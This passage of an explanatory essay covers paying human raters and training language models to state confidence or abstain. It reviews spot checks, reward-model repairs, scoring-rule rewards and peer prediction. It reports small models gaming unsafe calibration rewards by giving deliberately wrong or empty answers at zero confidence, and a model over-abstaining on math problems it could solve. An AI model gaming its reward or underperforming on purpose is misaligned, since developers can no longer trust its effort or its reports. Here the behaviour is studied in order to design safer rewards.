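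Real datasets fall between these cases. In three of the four that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, reducing the errors to a reasonable level would take roughly 100 to 500 checks per rater, even with the best possible test. If a rater judges 1,000 pairs a week and the developer assesses the rater weekly, an expert would have to repeat so much of the work that the developer might as well hire the expert to do the rating. The fourth dataset contained clearer preferences and needed far fewer checks.

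Fewer checks are needed when the correct answers are known for certain. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, studied estimates of quantities such as prices. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* reports a rule of thumb that the number of check questions for such tasks should be about the square root of the number of answers a worker gives, or about 32 for 1,000 answers.

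*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes comparing raters with themselves instead of with the expert. The developer shows some pairs twice and counts how often the rater makes the same choice. Careful raters should usually repeat their choices, even if their tastes are unusual, while someone tossing a coin does so only half the time. If a fully attentive rater repeats 99% of choices, one who tosses a coin for a fifth of the pairs repeats about 89%. Telling the two apart with the same 10% error then takes about 35 repeated pairs, or about 120 if the attentive rater repeats only 90%.

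Raters can easily fake consistency, though. In the model, careless raters choose at random, but a rater who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading either one. The method can also penalize honest doubt, because someone who finds two answers equally good may choose differently the second time and lose money. Offering a tie or an "unsure" option might help, since a doubtful rater could then give the same report twice, but a careless rater could do the same without reading the answers.

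Inconsistency may also be more than random noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it leaned in particular directions in two preference datasets. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Removing them also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers see this as evidence that developers are mistaking noise for human values, which would support monitoring consistency. But paying for consistency could also change whose views the reward model learns, so developers should check for that before using the method.

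### Raters who dislike risk

All-or-nothing pay is hard on people who can't afford to lose. Under the multiplicative rule with a 10-cent start, a worker who is 90% sure of three answers earns an average of 58 cents, but gets no bonus 27% of the time. The risk of getting nothing grows with the number of check questions. With 100, even a worker who was 99% sure of every answer would lose the bonus 63% of the time. The rule therefore suits a handful of checks with indisputable answers, not the dozens or hundreds that preference ratings seem to need.

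Risk aversion also distorts the reports, because it leads workers to express more doubt than the threshold calls for. For a worker who values money by its square root, 40 cents is only twice as good as 10. Doubling the bonus then raises its value to the worker by only 41%, so the worker answers only when more than 71% sure, instead of 50%.

Shah and Zhou reply that a task takes a few minutes and pays a few tens of cents. Someone who does dozens or hundreds of tasks a day will earn close to the average, so the risk on each one hardly matters. They also show how to adjust the payments if the organizer knows how workers value money. For the square-root worker, the bonus would start at 1.25 cents and quadruple with each right answer, up to the same maximum of 80 cents. But workers differ, and an organizer would rarely know each one's attitude to risk.

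For preference raters, a gentler option is a linear contract, in which pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares this with a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark. It measures how far each contract falls short of an ideal in which the developer can see how carefully the rater works. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks as 1/n for linear contracts and as 1/√(n log n) for pass-mark bonuses. Going from 25 to 100 checks cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under a linear contract, but to about two-fifths under a pass mark. No other contract shrinks the shortfall faster than 1/n.

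Pass marks do worse because, as the number of checks grows, a careful rater becomes almost certain to pass and can relax until only just above the mark. Some risk of failing remains, and raters who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing it. In this model, more checks are needed only because raters dislike risk. For a rater who cares only about average pay, a linear contract reaches the ideal with a single check, which agrees with the algebra for rare checks.

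Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in pass marks, because a developer can choose the mark so that raters' effort stays within a known distance of the target. A linear contract does not guarantee this.

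## The case for leaving raters' incentives alone

Skeptics doubt that check questions, bonuses and allowances for raters' attitudes to risk are worth the work of setting them up. They argue that most raters already report what they think, and that developers can correct a bias against doubt more easily by adjusting the reward model or the rating form than by changing how raters are paid.

### Why plain asking may be enough

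A flat fee pays the same whatever a rater reports, so it rewards neither honesty nor lying, and most people prefer to tell the truth when they gain nothing by lying. A rater who compares two answers about the capital of Mauritania has no stake in which one wins. A payment rule can create a stake. The simple multi-task rule, for example, can pay raters more for hiding doubt than for admitting it.

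Lehmann reviewed more than 25 rules for paying people without an answer key, and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. There is little evidence that they work, and it is weak, which Lehmann blames mainly on the rules' complexity. People respond to a payment rule as they perceive it, so a rule that they can't follow won't influence them as intended. Designers have often proved stronger theorems by using rules that are harder to explain. Even so, no theorem guarantees a strong incentive, and no rule fully prevents collusion.

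Payments can also make reports worse. Lehmann warns that they may confuse people, encourage them to coordinate their answers, or weaken their wish to do the job well for its own sake. The scoring can also go wrong. In a survey that asked experts about future energy prices, the Bayesian truth serum would have given high scores to forecasts that oil would rise by 11% to 25% or by more than 50%, but a negative score to a forecast in between. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the rule's assumptions didn't hold. Lehmann thinks simply asking people "mostly does just fine", so a new rule should have to do better than that.

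This verdict applies to peer prediction and related methods, not to scoring against known answers. Lehmann also calls for simpler designs and randomized trials, so a better rule may still be possible. One of the review's criticisms applies less to RLHF. Most of the theorems assume that each person receives a single signal and reports it, which Lehmann considers unrealistic for complex forecasts but reasonable for labeling data.

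### Repairing the reward model

Honest raters may still dislike hedges, and reward models exaggerate that dislike. In 2024 Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs that require no new ratings and no answer key. The first retrains the reward model:

1. The developer takes existing pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and adds an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10.
2. The developer makes two copies of each answer, one with a random high number and one with a random low number.
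3. Further training teaches the reward model to score the confident copy higher if raters chose the answer, and the doubtful copy higher if they rejected it.
4. The developer uses the repaired reward model to train the language model.

The second repair leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. The developer removes the stated confidence from an answer, gets a score r from the reward model, and compares it with m, a running average of recent scores. If c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

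r + 2(r − m)(c − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1. If an answer scores 3, the language model's reward is 4.6 when it states 90% confidence and 1.4 when it states 10%. If an answer scores −1, the reward is −2.6 at 90% and 0.6 at 10%. The model therefore gets more reward by stating high confidence in above-average answers and low confidence in below-average ones.

This formula is not a strictly proper scoring rule because the reward is linear in c. A model that expects an answer to score even slightly above average does best by claiming certainty. Both repairs also substitute approval for truth. If raters chose a polished but wrong answer, the first repair would teach the reward model to favor stating that answer with high confidence.

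Leng and colleagues tested the repairs on two small language models and six sets of questions. In most cases the repairs reduced the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with little loss of accuracy. On commonsense questions, the second repair cut a Llama model's calibration error from 17 percentage points to 5. The repair made the model less confident, but its confidence was hardly any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 58% of the time both before and after the repair, counting ties as half. On math problems that the model had to answer without showing its work, it was right only about 10% of the time, and its calibration error was still 80 points after the repair.

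The method that Fein and colleagues published in 2026 doesn't involve any retraining:

1. The developer writes answers to several hundred questions in two forms, one plain and one that starts with "I'm not entirely sure".
2. The developer runs both forms through the reward model and records its activations, the long list of numbers it computes just before the final score.
3. Subtracting the average list for plain answers from the average list for hedged ones gives a direction that represents hedging.
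4. For every new answer, the developer removes the part of the activations that lies along this direction, and the reward model scores what is left.

The reward model scores h − (p·h)p instead of h, where h is the list of activations and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. This repair nearly eliminated the average penalty of 22.6 percentage points for hedging a right answer. Afterward, the effect of hedging ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6 across the five reward models. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

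After the repair, how often each form of an answer won depended on whether the reward model could pick out the right answer when all the answers were plain. If the repair had simply made hedging irrelevant to the reward models' scores, each form would have won about half the time. The table shows how often the top model on the leaderboard scored a plain right answer above a hedged version of the same answer.

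| Question set | Picked the right answer: before repair | Picked the right answer: after repair | Picked a wrong answer: before repair | Picked a wrong answer: after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 100% | 60% | 100% | 51% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 100% | 65% | 99% | 34% |
| Questions with plausible wrong options | 99% | 74% | 87% | 23% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench) | 93% | 59% | 91% | 47% |

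After the repair, across all five reward models and four question sets, the plain form won 55.5% to 76.5% of the time when the reward model had picked the right answer, and 13.4% to 60.8% when it had not. So the repaired models mostly favored directness when they had picked correctly and hedging when they had not. This is sensible, but it depends on the reward model's accuracy. A reward model that wrongly gives a correct answer a low score would reward a language model for hedging that answer.

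The right strength of the repair also varies between reward models. Fein and colleagues used a similar method on answers labeled with low, medium or high confidence. In one reward model, it raised the correlation between the label that the model scored highest and the answer's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In the leaderboard's top model, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because it removed useful information along with the bias. Half-strength removal avoided this loss. To find the right setting, a developer needs some questions with known answers.

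### Changing the rating task

The easiest change is to tell raters what to value. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public guidelines for its models' behavior, calls for openness about knowledge and confidence. Raters could also follow OpenAI's ranking, which puts "I don't know" between a right answer and a wrong one. If they preferred right answers to abstentions as consistently as they preferred abstentions to noticed errors, an abstention would score halfway between a right answer and a noticed error. As in the earlier example with those scores, the model's confidence threshold would reach 50% only if raters noticed every error. Instructions can lead raters to value admissions of doubt more, but they don't help raters spot invented facts.

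A "tie" or "unsure" option lets raters report their doubt. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose a guess over "I don't know", but 20 of those 70 can't tell whether the guess is right. If those 20 can tick "unsure", and the developer counts each tick as half a vote for each side, the guess wins 60% of the vote instead of 70%. In the earlier example with τ at 0.25, the trained model would guess 84% of the time instead of 97%. If the developer discarded the "unsure" ratings instead, the model would guess 89% of the time.

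People seem to use options such as "unsure" and "tie" sensibly. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) examines data from ten people who sorted 2,999 consumer complaints into categories and could decline to answer. They answered 97.2% of the easiest tenth and 82.7% of the hardest tenth. Individual response rates ranged from about 75% to 97%, so an "unsure" from one person may mean less than an "unsure" from another. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties on the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena were most common between models of similar quality. Discarding those ties made the differences between models look larger than they were.

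Evidence on whether these options improve training is mixed:

- *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tested a form on which raters record their hesitation. Reward models trained on these ratings reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for either-or choices and 75.8% for graded scales. They were also better calibrated. A language model trained with the hesitation data beat a baseline 69.9% of the time, compared with 62.3% for either-or data.
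- *PLC-DPO* (2026) adds a "tie" category to preference training, which weakens the effect of pairs without a clear winner. In tests that replaced up to 30% of the pairs with ties, the category picked up both the artificial ties and real human disagreement.
- *SoliReward* (2025), on video generation, argues that training only on wins and losses exaggerates score differences, which a model can then exploit.
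- *RENEW* (2026) found that including ties made a small and inconsistent difference in game-like tasks with simulated preferences.

These gains are in the quality of scores and answers, not in abstention. A rater's doubt about which answer is better also differs from doubt expressed in an answer. An "unsure" vote can stop a reward model from learning something false, but it doesn't train the language model to say "I don't know".

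Fact-checking tools address the errors that raters miss. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, raters can use a search engine and are asked to explain each preference briefly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy improves with more elaborate help. They asked people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters did better than it did.

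The researchers then gave raters different parts of the AI's work on those hard sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they followed the AI too often, and did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The most accurate method, at 91.3%, used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and a majority vote of raters with the evidence when it wasn't.

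The evidence stopped helping as the pool of raters gained practice and their unaided accuracy rose to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy. The experiment also discouraged honest doubt. Raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions asked them to avoid it, and the researchers counted it as a wrong answer.

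AI raters benefit from similar changes. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on comparing long factual answers. A fact-checking tool raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%. A better prompt alone raised it to 78%, and the two together raised it to 80%. Clearer instructions may therefore provide most of the benefit for developers who use AI raters.

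### Who does the checking?

Supporters of incentives can accept that few raters lie. They worry more about raters who give an honest opinion without checking anything. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters judged about 14 of the harder sentences an hour, or one every four minutes. At a flat fee of $1 per sentence, that pace would earn a rater $14 an hour, while skimming a sentence a minute would earn $60. Hourly pay would remove the reason to rush, but it wouldn't reward careful work. Lehmann makes the same point about unrewarded effort, and cites an experiment in which people did more work to gather information when their pay depended on other people's answers.

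They also object that a repair needs some way to tell when doubt is warranted. Leng and colleagues rely on raters' choices for this, and Fein and colleagues rely on information already in the reward model. Both sources can be wrong about the answers that most need a warning.

Skeptics can reply that a small number of correct labels may be enough, without changing raters' incentives. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines models that learn from an AI judge when to abstain. It suggests skipping the judge and using the model's own vote, meaning how strongly its repeated answers agree. With a cutoff checked on a labeled sample, this worked as well as a full answer key. Using the judge could also lead a model to give up a whole category of questions after just twelve rejected answers, even though it still knew the answers.

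If this result holds more widely, developers could teach abstention on factual questions without any information about doubt from raters. They would still need trusted answers for the labeled sample, and could use the same answers for spot checks. The choice would then depend on whether a few hundred trusted answers are more useful for setting the model's cutoff or for motivating raters. But on questions without an answer key, developers who leave incentives alone have to rely on raters to look carefully without being paid for it.

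## Do models trained on scoring rules learn doubt or game the score?

Besides using trusted answers to set a model's cutoff, a developer can use them throughout training to score the model's stated confidence or penalize its mistakes. Researchers have tried this on open models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which are small compared with the leading models. Most of the trained models learned to doubt the answers that were more likely to be wrong, but under some rewards they learned to stop trying to answer correctly.

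### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model reasoned, gave an answer, analyzed its own uncertainty and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. It scored 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss, which is the squared gap between its stated confidence and that score. A second copy was trained with only the point for a right answer.

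| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 53 points | 54% |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 50% |
| HotpotQA | Correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 3 points | 69% |
| Six other question sets | None | 53.3% | 40 points | 54% |
| Six other question sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 46 points | 50% |
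| Six other question sets | Correctness minus Brier loss | 56.2% | 21 points | 68% |

The copy rewarded only for correctness became more accurate, but its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier loss fixed much of this while barely reducing accuracy. Requiring the correctness-only copy to analyze its uncertainty was not enough by itself, as it lowered calibration error on HotpotQA by only 3 points.

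A developer could get similar results without changing the reward. In a parallel experiment on math problems, Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. The classifier's calibration error was 10 points, the same as the Brier-loss model's, and it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It did somewhat worse on other subjects, and using it requires running two large models instead of one.

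In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B answer trivia questions and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They used the logarithmic rule to train the stated confidence but not the answers. Calibration error fell from 35 points to 2, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 86% of the time, up from 59%. In the same test, Leng and colleagues' two fixes, which rely on reward models, left calibration errors of 33 and 36 points, so scoring confidence against checked answers seems to make a large difference. A small classifier that used the model's internal activations was as well calibrated as the retrained model. The model therefore already held much of the information it needed, and training taught it to express that information as a number.

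Wu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on math problems with a version of the Brier-based reward, then tested it on 100 very hard ones. Its calibration error was 18 points, compared with 56 for a copy trained only on correctness and 16 for GPT-5. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems and the small model only 40%, but the small model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The comparison gives the small model an advantage because it was trained on math problems under this reward, while GPT-5 was only asked for its confidence.

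*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model trained on a scoring rule learns only from the confidence values it produces during training. If it always says 90% or 95%, it never learns that 40% would have scored higher.

### When a deliberate error pays

A developer who cares a lot about calibration might give it more weight, and this can backfire. Suppose the reward is 1 point for a right answer minus twice the Brier loss. At stated confidence c, a right answer earns 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −2c². If a model has a probability p of being right and says so, its average Brier loss is p(1 − p), and its average reward is

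p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

This expected reward is negative whenever p is below 0.5, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, gets exactly 0. So when the model's best answer is more likely wrong than right, the model gets a higher expected reward by writing nonsense and giving it zero confidence. With a single Brier loss, the model's best answer, given with honest confidence, has an expected reward of p², which is always above zero, so the incentive to write nonsense disappears.

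The same calculation works for any weight k on the Brier loss. Honest effort earns an average of p(1 − k(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/k. With a weight of 4, a deliberate error would earn more than honest effort on every question the model has less than a 75% chance of answering correctly. The table shows the average reward for honest effort under four reward functions, all of which give 0 for a deliberate error with zero confidence.

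| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier loss | Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | Correctness plus logarithmic score | Brier loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe from this kind of gaming. Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. Reporting confidence honestly must give the highest reward on average. An honest model must also get a higher average reward when its answer is more likely to be right. The doubled Brier loss breaks this last requirement.

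They reduced these requirements to a test that a developer can apply to any formula. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe if there is a function h(c), negative everywhere, such that

f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c × h(c)

and if, at confidence near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The equations for the slopes guarantee that honest confidence pays best. They also make the gap f(c) − g(c) grow with confidence. That gap is the rate at which an honest model's average reward rises as its chance of being right improves. If the gap isn't negative at zero confidence, it is positive everywhere above, and a better answer always earns more.

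At zero confidence, right and wrong answers both score 0 with a single Brier loss, so it just passes. Doubling the loss makes it fail, because a right answer then scores −1 while a wrong one still scores 0. The logarithmic score fails at any weight, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. A developer can avoid this by giving the score a small weight and keeping stated confidence away from zero. Bani-Harouni and colleagues could use the logarithmic score safely because their training never changed the answers.

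To see whether models exploit unsafe rewards, Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B with each one. With the Brier or logarithmic score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets. The table shows accuracy when right answers also earned a point. The harder questions in the modified HotpotQA set lacked one or both of the relevant sources.

| Question set | Correctness only | Minus Brier loss | Minus twice the Brier loss | Plus logarithmic score |
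|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0% | 0% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |

The HotpotQA results match the algebra. Under the doubled loss, the model gave about a sixth fewer right answers on easy questions and less than half as many on hard ones. Some replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This is close to an honest abstention, and a user who prefers no answer to a doubtful one might not mind.

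The DeepMath result is harder to defend, because the model gave up even on easy problems, though it could have learned to solve more than half of them. Early in training it was probably right less than half the time, so giving up scored better than trying before it had a chance to improve. But on hard BigMath problems, the doubled loss did almost no damage, although the model solved only a third of them. Perhaps it nearly always solved some of those problems and nearly always failed the others, in which case it would have gained little from gaming the score. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when gaming occurs.

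Passing their test doesn't guarantee good results either. The reward that weights every threshold in the original penalty equally (c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one) passes it, yet training with that reward gave only 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems. *CalibraRL* (2026) caps the reward for a wrong answer at −1, however low its confidence, so that errors can't get a positive reward. But if the penalty for misjudged confidence were heavy enough, honest effort on a hard question could average less than −1, and a deliberate error would again score higher.

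### Training a model to abstain

A model can learn to abstain without stating its confidence. *TruthRL* describes a simpler reward that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Researchers from Meta and two universities used it to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and let the model consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
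|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| +1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

RLHF hardly changed how often the model abstained, and a two-way reward, which treated abstentions as errors, stopped it from abstaining at all. With the three-way reward, the model gave half as many wrong answers as before and more right ones. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while a model trained with the two-way reward was wrong almost every time.

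Increasing the reward for abstaining led to more abstentions and fewer errors. Lowering the reward to −0.5, which sets the confidence threshold at 25%, cut abstentions to 15.4% and raised errors to 26.9%. Raising it to 0.5, which sets the threshold at 75%, increased abstentions to 33.7% and cut errors to 15.8%.

*Honesty over Accuracy* tested much higher penalties by training the small Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5 points, it got less than 2% wrong and abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

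The model trained with a penalty of 10 came close to that trap but recovered. After 80 training steps, it was abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on more than 95% of the harder ones. A developer who had stopped the run early would have concluded that the penalty was too high.

In a further experiment on competition math with a newer 4-billion-parameter model, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while right answers fell by only 1 point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems, many of which it could have solved.

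These models also scored better than one trained with Damani and colleagues' reward to state its confidence, at least when errors carried a penalty. But each suited only one penalty, whereas a model that states its confidence can serve users with different thresholds.

### Letting the user choose the threshold

Ideally, a user could tell a model how sure it must be before it answers. When Wu and colleagues trained a model with random thresholds in the prompts, the thresholds had little effect on its behavior. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model trained on varying penalties responded to them only weakly. Its abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across models each trained on a single penalty.

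In October 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traced the failure to GRPO, a popular training algorithm. GRPO takes several replies to the same question and calculates how much to reinforce each one:

1. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward.
2. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose half the replies in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention 0. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer earns −9. Subtracting the average gives −0.5 and 0.5 in the first case, and −4.5 and 4.5 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into −1 and 1, so the model gets the same training signal at both thresholds. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, and in those groups this normalization removes the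 threshold's effect on the size of the penalty.

The proposed remedy is to leave out the division. Penalties near a threshold of 100% would then dominate training, so the method also scales down all rewards at high thresholds, slightly at first and more strongly later. This scaling doesn't change which choice earns the most reward at any given threshold.

With these changes, as the requested threshold rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate across eight question sets rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. On two sets of math problems, its accuracy met every threshold tested. On SimpleQA Verified, which asks for obscure facts, its accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points. A 30-billion-parameter model was only slightly better, with an average shortfall of 37 points.

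Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success in the same month. They also left out the division, and trained Qwen3-14B in twelve runs on trivia questions. Making the penalty depend on the requested threshold brought no reliable improvement. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the model's answer rate by only about 2 percentage points, whether or not the penalty had varied in training. Each run used just 504 questions, so a larger run might have worked.

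They had better results with a separate selector that decides whether to show each answer. They trained it on 8,000 of the model's own answers, graded automatically. Compared with a filter based on the original model's assessment of its answers, the selector let through more answers to trivia questions (30.9% instead of 20.2%), and a smaller share of those were wrong (14.5% instead of 23.0%). The selector runs took less than a tenth of the computing time of the reinforcement learning runs.

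### How leading models compare

Researchers at Meta and ByteDance took part in several of these experiments, but the experiments used small open models, so they reveal little about how either company trains its products. Tests of leading models from 2025 suggest that their developers had not solved the problem. The 11 models in *Honesty over Accuracy* almost never abstained and typically got more than 10% of questions wrong.

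Wu and colleagues asked several leading models for their confidence on SimpleQA, an earlier version of the test of obscure facts:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 45 points |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 31 points |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 20 points |

The most accurate of the four models was the worst calibrated, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these figures may not apply to the newer ones.

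### Does the doubt carry over?

A model that has learned to express doubt about its trivia answers may still be overconfident about medicine. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, and its calibration error on other question sets was 21 points. That was about half the untrained model's error but seven times its own error on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar subjects, it also gave contradictory answers to the same question, with confidence levels that added up to more than 100%.

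Other experiments also had uneven results. Training on trivia cut the calibration error of Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model from 45 points to 11 on medical questions. On commonsense questions the error stayed at about 29 points, although the model became better at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Wu and colleagues' math-trained model answered only 6% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Training cut its calibration error there from 82 points to 46, but it remained far too confident.

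The ability to rank answers seems to transfer to a new subject better than the confidence levels do. A developer could correct the levels with a small labeled sample from the new subject. Without that correction, better ranking may not be enough. When Terven and colleagues moved their selector from trivia to another set of factual questions, it ranked answers better than the original model's own assessment did, but 43% of the answers it let through were wrong. At the requested thresholds, it scored worse than abstaining on every question.

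Models trained to abstain can also do so too often on other kinds of questions. In the *TruthRL* experiments, one comparison model was trained to imitate examples that paired questions it couldn't answer with "I don't know". It then abstained on 91% of a set of school math problems, most of which the original model could solve. The model trained with *TruthRL*'s three-way reward abstained on 2.7% of them and made fewer mistakes than the original.

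Long answers raise a different problem because some parts may be right and others wrong. Wu and colleagues had their model write math solutions in steps and state its confidence in each step. The training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so the researchers combined the step confidences into a single number and scored that. Multiplying them can hide overconfidence. If a wrong solution has ten steps at 80% confidence each, its overall confidence is 11%, which is suitably low even though the confidence in each step is high. Using the lowest step confidence worked better because the model then has to assign its doubt to a particular step. With GPT-5 judging the steps, this method cut the calibration error for individual steps from 46 points to 26. It still needs a final answer that someone can check, which essays and advice don't have.

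Even short factual answers can be hard to grade. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 replies and found that the automatic grader had wrongly marked 40 of them as errors, often because a correct answer didn't match the wording in the answer key. They didn't pick the replies purely at random, so this isn't an estimate of the overall error rate. Tan and colleagues warn that such grading errors can distort the confidence a model learns to state.

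For questions without an answer key, Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest using an AI judge or a reward model trained on human preferences to grade answers as correct or incorrect. They didn't test this, and a model trained that way would learn to predict approval rather than truth.

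## Do raters settle on the truth or on an agreed answer?

Without an answer key, a developer who wants to pay raters for honesty can only compare their reports with one another. Raters might then earn the money by settling on the same answer instead of reporting what they see, as many people did in the first controlled experiment on peer prediction.

### Why an agreed answer is always possible

A payment rule that uses only raters' reports can change how much uninformative equilibria pay, but it can't remove them. If all the other raters ignore the answers they are judging, a rater learns nothing about their reports by reading the answers. Because pay depends only on the reports, the best-paid report is the same whatever the rater reads, so the rater gains nothing by reading. Every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize. That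 includes the game in which raters must report without seeing the answers, and its equilibrium is still an equilibrium when they are free to look.

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested payments that make the problem easy to see. The players imagine that they are children on Halloween night, visiting a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20% of the candy at A and 70% at B, and the rest is gummy bears. Each child secretly gets one candy from the same house. A clown then asks what they got and pays each child by comparing the claim with another child's:

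| Player's claim | Peer claims M&M's | Peer claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

The house stands for the quality of an answer, and the candy for a rater's impression of it. If the peer is honest, a player with M&M's earns an average of 92 cents by telling the truth and 67 cents by lying, while a player with a gummy bear averages 90 cents by telling the truth and 57 cents by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays 91 cents on average. But if everyone always claims M&M's, they each earn $1.50, and a player who is the only one to claim a gummy bear gets 30 cents.

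Once more than about 21% of a player's peers always claim M&M's, a player with a gummy bear earns more by lying and claiming M&M's too. In a group of three, one such peer is enough.

### Halloween on Mechanical Turk

Gao and colleagues recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk and explained the game in an 11-page tutorial, followed by a quiz. 1,988 people played 861 games. Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. The players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims from earlier rounds. Each player earned $1 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

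The researchers tried five versions. The first used the payments above, and the second paid the same for matching on either candy. In the third and fourth, a player's pay depended on the claims of all three other players, which let the researchers make identical claims less attractive. In the fifth, each person played alone for a flat 90 cents a round.

| Version | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Average pay in the experiment | Games that ended in the honest equilibrium |
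|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Payments above | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | $1.13 | About 5% |
| 2. Equal pay for either match | $0.98 | $1.50 | $1.05 | Under 4% |
| 3. Identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.87 | None |
| 4. Identical claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | $0.57 | None |
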